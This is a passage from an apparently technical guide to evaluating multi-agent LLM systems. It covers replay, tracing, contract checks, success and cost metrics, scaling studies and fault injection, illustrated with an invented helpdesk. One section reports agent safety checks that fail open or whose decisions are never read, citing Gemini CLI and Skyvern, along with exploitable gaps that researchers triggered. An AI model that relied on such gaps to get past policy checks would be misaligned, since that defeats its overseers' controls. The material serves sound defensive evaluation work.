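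In Han's experiment, 43 of the 72 runs with a broken admission rule still gave the right answer. Most of the other 29 hit a limit on output length before giving any answer, and when Han raised the limit, 58 of the 72 were right. Han also broke rules for delivering information, maintaining shared state and carrying out decisions, and all of those runs failed because the breaks left no way to reach the right answer. A correct answer can therefore hide a violation, but the tasks were built for the experiment, so the results don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

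The same method would work on the helpdesk. The evaluator keeps steps 1 to 4, restores the date in the message at step 5, and lets the drafting agent continue. The evaluator should run this step several times with the date and several times without it, because the drafting agent's model is running live and could produce the right date by chance. If the replies give 14 May mostly when the message includes it, the missing date was a cause of the error. Automated attribution methods try to identify the responsible agent from the trace without this experiment, so their accuracy must be validated separately.

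### What a replay has to store

Freezing the first part of a run requires being able to reproduce it. Paduraru and colleagues store the seed, the tool outputs (or stubs, which are stand-ins that return prepared responses), the retrieved text and the schedule of injected faults, and they expect this to allow deterministic reproduction. But they don't list the model's replies, and the seed isn't enough to recover those when the model runs on a provider's servers.

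A seed controls the random draws that pick each word from the model's probabilities, but the probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two words are almost tied, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

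*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order can change with the size of the batch of requests that the server processes together, so one user's output can depend on how busy the server is. Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order changes between requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and gets exactly the same result each time.

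The providers don't promise exact repetition either. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic", and OpenAI provides a fingerprint that changes when it alters its systems. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. A local model is easier to control. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay with a fixed seed when a local model handled one request at a time.

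For hosted models, the system can store every reply and return it during the replay instead of calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) files each reply under a hash, a short code computed from the whole request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions. An identical request returns the stored reply, but changing even one word of the prompt produces a different hash, so the system can't reuse the old reply.

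A replay therefore needs a rule for requests that match nothing in the record. It can stop or call the model or tool live. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool responses isn't enough if the agent asks different questions, and that the evaluator should reset any simulated state that the tools can change. For example, if the first helpdesk run closes a ticket, the replay has to start with that ticket open.

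*Repair or Resample?* measures how much stored results help reproduce failures. Its replay system, SymTrace, saves the task, the initial state, the configuration, the order of events and every model and tool result. It returns a stored result only if the new request matches the recorded one in position and content, and otherwise stops. The study used 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. Rerunning the whole task with the temperature at zero reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for SymTrace. The rates for reproducing it three times in a row were 41% and 52%. SymTrace still fell well short of 100%, probably because it reproduces a run only up to a chosen step and generates the rest live.

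An evaluator can also choose which parts of a run to execute live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) reuse some recorded model and tool results and run the others with new code, so that a past failure becomes a test of a proposed fix. For all six recorded failures, their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, though the model calls were simulated. Three of the five replay modes in *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, rerun nothing and only inspect the stored record. Evaluators who call a run "replayable" should therefore state which parts run again.

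### Adding the records to an existing system

A team can get most of these records without rebuilding its agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps an existing system and builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Developers mark where each run, phase, agent turn, message, model call or tool call begins and ends, and llmmas-otel records each one as a span, a timed entry linked to the entries around it.

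The span for a message records the sender, the receiver, the channel, a short preview and a hash of the text. The tool can also inject faults at the same points, such as a dropped message or a tool timeout. It marks each fault on the usual span, so a faulty run has the same kinds of entries as a clean one and an evaluator can compare the two.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried this on a two-agent demo and on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition and delayed either one model call or one message by a second. In the demo, runs took an average of 1.05 seconds longer with the delayed model call and 1.30 seconds longer with the delayed message. In ChatDev, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds.

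They interpret the ChatDev result as a small delay cascading through many later interactions. But ordinary variation between runs could explain much of it. Agents may write a longer program or go through more rounds of review in one run than in another, and a 48-second difference would then look like a 48-fold amplification of the delay. The medians were much lower, at 14 and 7 seconds, so a few slow runs probably raised the averages. The experiment shows that the tool works on a real system, but it is weak evidence that delays cascade.

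Compared with a Message-Action Trace, llmmas-otel covers the step, the agent and the action well. It doesn't evaluate contracts, and its main fields for a model call describe the request but not the reply, so a team would have to add contracts and storage for replay. It also has no separate span for reading or writing memory, so for configuration B of the helpdesk, it wouldn't show whether the drafting agent looked for the date in shared memory. The tool doesn't yet compare pairs of runs or rank likely causes, so people have to inspect the traces themselves.

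### Checks that look better than they are

Many agent systems already check their model calls, but those checks often cover too little. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a model and acts on its reply. For each place, a language-model agent worked out what the program should guarantee, using a description of the task but not the code. A second agent listed what the code enforced, and a third compared the two. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results at each stage.

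At 82% of these places, the code ran checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% of the places met every expected condition, and 63% of all expected conditions were at least partly unmet. The usual problem was that the program checked the form of a reply but not its meaning. It might confirm that the reply named a tool without confirming that the agent was allowed to use it. Many rules also existed only as instructions to the model. The code never verified 67% of the conditions that developers placed in the prompt phase.

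Two of the systems show how a trace could satisfy the "verify before acting" contract without real protection. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. The check approves the call if the request fails or if the model's reply is empty or unreadable. Skyvern, which controls a web browser, has a policy check that correctly denied a dangerous click in every run, but the code that performs the clicks never read the decision. In both cases, a log would show a verification step followed by an action. An evaluator should therefore give the checker drafts that it ought to reject, and confirm that it rejects them and that the emails don't go out.

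The 63% figure overstates the danger. Other analysts might have expected somewhat different conditions, and Weng and colleagues judged only 17% of the gaps technically exploitable. They still found 60 underlying weaknesses where enforcing a missing condition would block or limit the harm, and they triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and completely closed 23 of the weaknesses.

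### When the records can't settle the question

A contract can only test what the log contains. For example, the "verify before acting" contract fails a run when the log has no verification step before an action. If the team forgot to log the helpdesk's checking tool, every email would look unverified, even if it had been checked. Because the contract templates return only pass or fail, the contract would fail every run that sent an email.

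Han adds a third verdict, "unknown". A violation is supported if every possible run that fits the records breaks the rule, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. A missing record doesn't show that the event never happened, so to conclude that the drafting agent skipped the check, the evaluator needs a log that is known to include every use of the checking tool. Removing records can change a definite verdict to unknown but can't reverse it.

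Han applied the contracts to 156 multi-agent traces from a public collection called TraceElephant. For 147 of them, the records didn't contain enough information to answer any of the questions. The other 9 were only enough to rule out one narrow kind of delivery failure, and none of the 156 established a violation. The contracts require specific internal records that the collection rarely includes, so this result is only weak evidence of how often those systems broke their rules. But it does show that a team can't count on recovering such information from old logs.

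Han also tested how much internal records help a language model find violations. Given only the agents' messages and the final action, the model identified the broken rule in 26% of cases. With records such as each agent's actual input and the versions of shared state, it did so in 63%. But when Han removed the decisive records, the model gave a definite answer in 576 of 768 cases where the correct answer was "unknown".

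Writing the contracts into the prompt reduced this to 53 of 533. That comparison covers only completed outputs, about 78% of the total, and Han's preregistered test was inconclusive. The improvement also didn't fully carry over to another system. Removing irrelevant records should never change a verdict. The verdict stayed the same in all 287 completed pairs on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs on another team's workflow.

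Unknown verdicts can also bias a comparison between configurations. Every proposed action in configuration B passes through the mediator, so B may have much more complete logs than A. If the evaluator counts unknowns as passes, A could appear to break fewer rules only because it records less. Both configurations need the same logging, and the evaluator should report the share of unknown verdicts for each.

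### Duties in ordinary language, and private data

Some rules can't be turned into an exact test. A program can check that any date in a reply matches the shipping service's response. It's harder to check "it should reach you before the weekend", and harder still to check that a reply doesn't mislead the customer. Weng and colleagues ran into this limit, which was one reason 15 of their 38 fixes were only partial. It helps to split such a rule into the part that code can decide and the part that needs a person or an LLM judge. Reporting the two results separately keeps readers from assuming that the judge's opinion is as certain as the code's result.

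A useful log may also contain a lot of private information. Paduraru and colleagues keep only IDs, hashes and redacted parameters in the state summary, which is enough for many contracts. But replay needs the full text of model replies and tool results, and in the helpdesk those contain names, addresses and complaints. Hashing doesn't always protect private data. Someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so a team should use a keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute.

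For planned tests, the simplest solution is to fill the database with invented customers so that the team can store everything. For failures involving real customers, the team can keep the redacted trace for routine checks and put the full record in a separate store with restricted access and a deletion date. After that date, the team still has the contracts' verdicts but can't replay the run to find out what caused them.

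## Measuring task success and its cost

With the traces in place, the evaluator can first measure how often the system did its task, the simplest of the four questions. The success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the number attempted, including runs that crash or time out. It excludes runs where the test setup itself broke, for example because the simulated database went offline when nobody had planned a fault. The evaluator should repeat such a run because it provides little evidence about the agents. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that makes this distinction. The library counts an agent's error against the score and gives errors in the environment or the simulated user their own labels.

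### Repeated runs of the same task

Two other measures use *k* runs of each task. One is the share of tasks with at least one success, often written pass@*k*. The other is the share of tasks where all *k* runs succeed, written pass^*k*. If task *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ on each run, the expected values are these averages over the tasks:

at least one success: mean of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

all runs succeed: mean of *p*ᵢᵏ

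Neither follows from the success rate alone. Configuration A of the invented helpdesk succeeds in 78% of its runs, but very different patterns of success across the 100 tasks could produce that figure.

| Pattern behind a 78% success rate (illustration) | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 78% of the time | 99.9% | 28.9% |
| Runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5 | 93.3% | 58.1% |
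| 78 tasks always succeed and 22 never do | 78% | 78% |

The middle row uses the correlation from the earlier helpdesk calculations and assumes that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution. If every task is equally hard, the agents can do all of them, so the team should find out what makes the agents inconsistent. If 22 tasks never succeed, running them again won't help, so the team should study those tasks.

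Success in at least one run matters only when there is a way to identify the successful run, such as running tests on a coding agent's patches. The helpdesk can't send a customer five replies, so success in all five runs is more informative there. It shows how often five customers with the same problem would all get the right result.

With exactly five runs per task, the evaluator can directly count the tasks where all five succeeded. For a smaller *k*, with *c* successes in *n* runs, the unbiased estimate of the probability that *k* runs all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 runs and *k* = 3, this is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%, but cubing overestimates on average because the observed rate is noisy.

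### Unfinished runs and tokens per success

Paduraru and colleagues treat a run as terminated if, within a set number of steps, it completes the task, aborts safely or explicitly reports failure. The non-termination rate is the share of runs that do none of these. A helpdesk run that ends by handing the customer to a human has terminated, even if it counts as a failure.

The success rate depends on the step limit, so the evaluator should report both. The progress contract's count of unresolved work helps to interpret runs that reach the limit. If the count was still falling, the run was probably just slow and might have succeeded with a higher limit. If it had stopped falling, the agents may have been delegating in circles or waiting for an approval, and a higher limit would mostly waste tokens.

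Tokens per successful run divides all the tokens by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of failed runs. The helpdesk's clean runs (illustration) give:

| | Successes in 500 runs | Tokens per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 390 (78%) | 40,000 | about 51,300 |
| Configuration B | 375 (75%) | 60,000 | 80,000 |

The 3-point gap in success is too small to show which configuration would succeed more often on new tasks. If their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across the shared tasks, as the earlier power calculation assumed, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to +8 points, so B could be slightly better.

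The difference in tokens per success is much less sensitive to the success rates. B uses 1.56 times as many tokens per success as A, nearly all because it uses 1.5 times as many per run. Even if B succeeded every time, it would use 60,000 tokens per success, still more than A. This measure can't show whether B's extra tokens are worthwhile, since that depends on how serious a failure would be and on what B gains in robustness or compliance.

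An average can also hide a few runs that use far more tokens than the rest. Emde and colleagues examined a case where the software limited an agent to five clarifying questions to the user. GPT-5-mini misread the error message about this limit and repeated the same call up to 23 times. It could still reach its goals, but often used at least ten times as many tokens as other models. Reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the average would reveal such runs.

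### The scaling study

The study that found teams helped with financial analysis but hurt performance in Minecraft is relevant to whether the helpdesk needs a team. Its January 2026 version, by Kim and colleagues, covered 180 configurations. The current version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260.

The study compares five architectures. The first is a single agent that can take up to ten steps. In the second, three agents work independently, and a final step joins their outputs. In the centralised version, an orchestrator directs three workers. In the decentralised version, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid version has an orchestrator but also lets the workers exchange some messages directly. The study tested each architecture with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and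 with eight of those models on two more.

Kim and colleagues kept prompts and tools the same and capped the total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. They also report matching reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They can't have matched total tokens, because centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% and 46.6%) but had about a third as many successes per token. Extra compute may therefore explain some of the teams' gains. The results where teams did worse are more convincing, because extra compute would normally help a team.

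The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change when a team replaced it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
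| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so the average is almost useless for predicting whether a team will help with a particular task.

**When one agent is already good.** Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

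0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the mean. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%.

A simple model of debate shows why strong agents might gain less from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, supposes that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy falls whenever it starts above *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 45% rise to 57% after one round, while agents that start at 78% fall to about 77%. The model assumes that these probabilities don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which is probably false in a real debate.

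The evidence for a threshold near 45% is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each configuration ran on only 20 tasks from these benchmarks, so its score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. The regression represents saturation as the product of the single agent's score and the number of agents. This term has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but 0.105 when the analysis allows for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

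Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains significant on its own. That result only shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well, not that adding agents is less useful on those tasks. The table also contains exceptions. Single agents scored below 45% on web research and command-line work, yet centralised teams did no better on the first and worse on the second.

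**What "17.2 times" means.** The study's best-known number is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues define two error-amplification ratios. The task-level ratio is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

*A*(task) = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

Based on the overall success rates, independent agents fail 63.0% of the time and a single agent fails 53.4% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is a trace-level ratio, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work comes from coordination failures between agents. On this measure, a single agent scores 1.0, centralised teams 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1 and decentralised teams 7.8. The 17.2 cannot be a ratio of wrong answers, because a single agent already fails more than half the time.

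It's also unclear what the trace-level ratio measures for independent agents, which have a coordination failure rate of 0% under the study's error categories because they don't coordinate. Each architecture has a single ratio for all six benchmarks, so the regression can't fully separate error amplification from other differences between the architectures. On its own, the ratio didn't significantly predict performance (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's score did.

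### How far the selection rule reaches

The fitted model chose the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a version that used only the language model's capability. The held-out configurations came from benchmarks that were also in the fitting data, so the 87% measures accuracy for new configurations on familiar tasks, although Kim and colleagues described it in January as accuracy on "unseen tasks".

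Its record on newer models is worse. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the model predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best, with a score of 0.56. The hybrids scored between 0.39 and 0.44, and a centralised or decentralised team scored highest each time. The model also predicted a score of 0.52 for a single agent, but the actual scores were 0.34 to 0.45. Its average error was only 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that was enough for it to pick the wrong architecture for all three LLMs.

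Success rates were also hard to predict on a benchmark left out of the fit. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". For the helpdesk, the threshold is a reason to test a single agent first and, if that agent already succeeds more than half the time, to ask for good evidence before building a team. The rule can't replace the comparison, because none of the six benchmarks covered customer service.

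### Other comparisons at equal budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to tools or checkers. Matching all six is difficult, but an exact match isn't always necessary. The single-agent baseline must use at least as much of the chosen resources as the team to show that the team helps, and no more than the team to show that it doesn't.

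His reanalysis of a 2025 debate study by Choi and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single attempt (67.0%) but worse than a majority vote over the agents' answers before the debate (74.7%).

Five votes is actually a cheap baseline for a debate of that size. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the other agents' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

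*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the reply's share of the tokens in one attempt. The first term counts the agents' own calls, and the second counts the messages they read. Five agents debating for two rounds, with prompts as long as replies, cost as much as 10 + 10 = 20 attempts.

Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that used repeated attempts or a matched budget. Of 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage once the baseline could use several attempts. The tasks in such studies often have short answers that are easy to combine by voting. Voting among five customer emails makes little sense, so the helpdesk needs the draft-and-revise baseline instead.

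*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and giving each system the same number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate, the best of the teams, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models barely reasoned at that budget. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

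They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If *C* is everything a single agent can see, *M* is the messages that a team writes from it, and *Y* is the right answer, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information from the original context but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Real models miss details in long or cluttered inputs, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams can catch up there, because a good division of work gives each agent less to read.

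Equal budgets are also hard to enforce. With a 500-token budget, a sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 66.0% on one set of questions, compared with 60.0% for a single agent. But with the Gemini models, a single agent produced much less visible thinking than the budget allowed, while a team that made several calls produced more. The team may therefore have done more thinking under the same nominal limit.

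*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team again did no better than the single agent when both made the same number of model calls. When the team got two to three times as much compute, both scored 73.9%.

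Long engineering tasks give different results. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 5.5, spent $300 each on making a piece of code run faster on an AMD chip. The team made it 2.13 times as fast, and the single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. In another test, the two were close after spending $200. The single agent led on the workload it had been tuning, while the team led on two others that neither had seen. The team later led on all three, but by then it had spent $509.

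*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also reports an advantage for teams, on 12 tasks with numerical scores. It compares the result from ten communicating agents with the best result from ten agents working alone, each with 12 hours. This baseline is demanding because only the best of the independent attempts counts. But agents given equal hours may still use different numbers of tokens, and the teams' results varied a lot. On one task, two teams of 50 both scored 100, while twenty teams of five didn't beat independent agents. On another, a team of 100 scored only 27.5.

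These results don't necessarily contradict the studies where single agents did better. A question about a few linked facts fits easily into one agent's context, but hours of experiments probably don't. Agents that share what they tried can also avoid repeating one another's failures, and because a program can measure speed exactly, the team can tell which ideas worked. Teams don't always have an advantage in engineering work, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes CooperBench, where two coding agents that shared the work did worse than one.

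The helpdesk's tasks are closer to the short questions, since an order record and a shipping response fit easily in one context window. A single agent may well match or beat both A and B on task success, though it might do worse on containment or permissions.

### Comparing whole systems with MASEval

Two teams can use the same model and topology and still get different results if their frameworks differ. The framework is the software that runs the agents, passes messages, formats tool calls and handles errors. Emde and colleagues designed MASEval to compare complete systems, including the framework. A small adapter connects each system to MASEval through two functions, one that runs the agents and one that returns their messages. For each run, MASEval sets up the environment and agents, runs them, collects a separate message history for each agent, computes the scores and stores a report.

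Researchers combined three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex), three inexpensive models and three benchmarks, for 27 configurations. Tools, topologies and limits stayed the same, but each framework kept its own default prompts and error handling. The gap between the best and worst scores averaged 14.2 points when only the model changed and 12.4 points when only the framework changed. On a set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4% with smolagents and 59.5% with LlamaIndex.

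A description of a configuration should therefore include the framework, but these averages overstate its effect. Even if three systems were equally good, noise would create a gap between the best and worst scores. That gap would average about 5 points if each score had a standard error of 3 points. Noise inflates the gap between models too. The models all came from one price tier, and Emde and colleagues expect the choice of model to matter more when cheap models are compared with expensive ones.

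A team that wants to choose a framework and use it unmodified can test with the default prompts. A study of topology should run every topology in the same framework.

### Grading when several answers are acceptable

All these success rates depend on a rule for deciding what counts as success. Some helpdesk tasks have no single right reply, so the evaluator can't just compare the output with a stored answer. One option is a state check, which compares the state of the outside systems after the run with the state the task requires. For the illustrative question about the parcel, the check could require that the customer received exactly one email, that the ticket is closed, and that nothing else changed. The last condition would catch the ticket agent's write to the customer database.

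A state check passes any run that reaches the right result, whatever steps the agents took. A stricter method compares the agents' tool calls with an expected sequence, but it can reject a run that reached the same result by making the calls in a different order.

A state check can't show whether the email answered the customer's question, so the evaluator also needs a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or an LLM judge to apply. The Finance Agent benchmark uses expert-written rubrics. Tran and Kiela gave one judge the question, the system's answer, the reference answer and a short decision rule, and used the same judge for every architecture. The evaluator still has to compare an LLM judge's grades with those of human graders. For the helpdesk, a useful rubric would include specific criteria, such as whether the reply gives a delivery date and whether that date matches the shipping record.

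Partial credit gives a system points for completing part of a task. Emde and colleagues report it for one of their benchmarks, as the share of a task's goals that the agents achieved. It distinguishes near misses from complete failures, but it can reverse a ranking based on success rate. Suppose a refund has four required steps. One system completes all four in half its runs and none in the other half, while another always completes three. The first system has a higher success rate than the second (50% versus 0%) but a lower average partial score (50% versus 75%).

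The choice between full success and partial credit as the main measure depends on how useful or harmful a half-finished task is. A research report with three of its four sections is still useful, but a refund that the system pays and never records may be worse than no refund, because the next agent to read the ticket could pay it again. For tasks like the refund, the evaluator should use full success as the main measure and keep partial credit for diagnosis.

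Measures of coordination are an even weaker substitute for task success. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, neither the number of messages per turn (p = 0.585) nor the overlap between agents' work (p = 0.780) significantly predicted performance on its own. Their estimate of how much the agents' exchanges reduced uncertainty about the outcome correlated with the team's advantage in financial research (0.71), but only weakly in Minecraft (0.18). Agreement between agents can also be misleading. If the shipping agent reports the wrong date and the drafting agent accepts it, the customer gets the wrong date even though the agents agree.

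## Measuring robustness to disturbances and faults

A robustness test compares how a system performs on the same tasks with and without a disturbance. The score depends heavily on the disturbance, so it means little without a description of what went wrong, where, and how badly.

### Where disturbances enter, and how the evaluator picks them

| Entry point | Helpdesk example (illustration) | What limits its size |
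|---|---|---|
| Agent | The shipping agent's instructions leave its role unclear | Number of agents affected |
| Message | The shipping agent's message never reaches the drafting agent | Number of messages, share of the content |
| Tool | The shipping service times out | How often it fails, and for how long |
| Retrieval | A search for the refund policy returns an old version | Number of documents changed |
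| Memory | An outdated note replaces a newer one | Number and size of the writes |

Paduraru and colleagues propose similar limits for tools, retrieval and memory, and a limit on changed tokens in prompts. Their list has no category for messages between agents, so an evaluator of a multi-agent system has to add one.

The evaluator can pick disturbances in three ways. The first is to copy failures that happen in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories and used a language model to sort them, which left 13,824 usable failure reports. About 71% of these were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent, meaning the fault recurred on every call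 until someone fixed the cause. People probably report permanent faults more often than faults that disappear on a retry, so the researchers treat this mix of faults as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail.

The second way is to draw faults at random from a list. This covers rare faults, but the average score depends on which faults are listed. For example, adding harmless fault types would make every system look more robust.

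The third way is to search for the disturbance that does the most damage, as in the worst-case runs described earlier.

### Injecting a fault and checking that it arrived

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the point in the run, such as the message from the shipping agent to the drafting agent.
2. Apply the change after the sender has written the message and before the receiver reads it.
3. Check the trace to verify that the change reached the receiver.
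4. Compare the result with the matched clean run.

In their communication-fault study, Zhou and colleagues injected faults at three points: the request to the agent that does the work, the tool result that comes back, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. They did not inject faults into the message that starts the workflow, because losing it can prevent the agents from working together at all. Their clean runs went through the same interception software, which passed every message on unchanged, so any side effect of the software applied to both the clean and the faulted runs.

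The third step is easy to forget. Of the 16,200 faults that Zhou and colleagues scheduled, 318 never reached their target, and counting those runs as disturbed would have made the systems look slightly more robust. The problem was larger in the MCP study, where 55 of the 450 runs under the fault mix received no fault. In some of them, the agent never called a tool. The average task-completion score fell by 60% across all the runs, but by 67% when the 55 are excluded.

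Both figures are useful. The second measures how much damage a fault does when it occurs. The first also reflects how well a system avoids exposure to faults, which may be an advantage, since an agent that needs two tool calls has fewer chances to encounter a broken tool than one that needs nine.

To test how agents handle a symptom such as a timeout, evaluators should also inject it directly instead of disturbing the network, which may produce a different symptom or none. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network in 3,600 other runs, and 36% of these showed none of the symptoms they tracked. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%.

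### Clean-conditional loss

Zhou and colleagues measure the damage as the clean-conditional loss. It covers only disturbed runs whose matched clean run succeeded, and it is the share of these that fail:

*L* = (disturbed run fails and clean run succeeded) / (clean run succeeded).

Both counts include only runs where the fault occurred. In the invented helpdesk, suppose the evaluator drops the message carrying the shipping evidence to the drafting agent.

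| Illustration | Clean successes | Of these, fail when the message is lost | Clean-conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 390 | 312 | 80% |
| Configuration B | 375 | 90 | 24% |

Under B, the drafting agent can often find the evidence in shared memory.

Clean failures are left out so that the fault isn't blamed for tasks the system couldn't do anyway. This also leaves out any task that fails in the clean run but succeeds in the disturbed one. If 8 of A's 110 clean failures succeed in the disturbed runs, A's overall success rate with the fault is (78 + 8)/500, or about 17%. The evaluator should also report this rate.

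Under the earlier assumptions, about 11% of A's clean successes would fail on a repeat run even without the fault, as would 12.5% of B's, from (1 − 0.5) × 0.25. So the lost message adds about 69 percentage points to A's failures but only 11 or 12 to B's, and roughly half of B's measured loss may be ordinary variation.

The two percentages also cover different tasks. A's 390 clean successes may include hard tasks that B fails even without a disturbance, and hard tasks may be easier to disrupt. To check this, the evaluator can recalculate both losses using only the pairs of runs where A and B both succeeded without a disturbance.

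### Cost, budget and the success curve

Losing a whole message is a severe fault. To compare it with milder ones, Paduraru and colleagues give each disturbance a cost:

cost = *c*(tok) × changed tokens + *c*(hook) × faults triggered + *c*(mag) × size of the change to a response.

The three weights are for the evaluator to choose. If the helpdesk team sets them to 0.01, 1 and 3, and measures size as the share of a response that changes, the costs are:

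- Rewording a customer's email by 100 tokens: 1
- One timeout: 1
- Removing one of four fields from the shipping response: 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75
- Dropping the whole message: 1 + 3 = 4

The weighted disturbances add up over the run, and their total must stay within a set limit. The weights are a judgement about which disturbances are comparable, so the team should choose them before testing and check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

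Once each disturbance has a cost, the evaluator can draw a success curve. For each budget, the evaluator searches for the most damaging disturbance within it and plots the share of runs that still succeed.

| Budget (illustration) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Configuration B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The averages come from the trapezium rule, which joins the points with straight lines, takes the area underneath, and divides by the width. The two end points count half:

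A: (0.78/2 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20/2) / 3 = 0.43

B: (0.75/2 + 0.66 + 0.57 + 0.51/2) / 3 = 0.62

B is more robust overall, but A does slightly better when nothing goes wrong, which the averages don't show. Suppose a share *q* of real tasks meets a disturbance as bad as the worst one at budget 1, and the rest run clean. A then succeeds in 0.78 − 0.28*q* of tasks and B in 0.75 − 0.09*q*, so B succeeds more often only if *q* is more than 0.03/0.19, or about 16%. A helpdesk with reliable services might see far fewer disturbances than that.

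The average also depends on the largest budget tested. If the team tested only up to a budget of 1, A would average 0.64 and B about 0.71, a much smaller gap. It's better to publish the whole curve and use the average only as a summary.

### What a second evidence path protects against

Zhou and colleagues report the largest set of results on message faults. Their 100 tasks cover online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. In their Sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to a final decision agent. The Flat workflow is the same chain with a direct route from the worker to the decision agent. In the Hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates to one worker, then checks the worker's evidence and decides.

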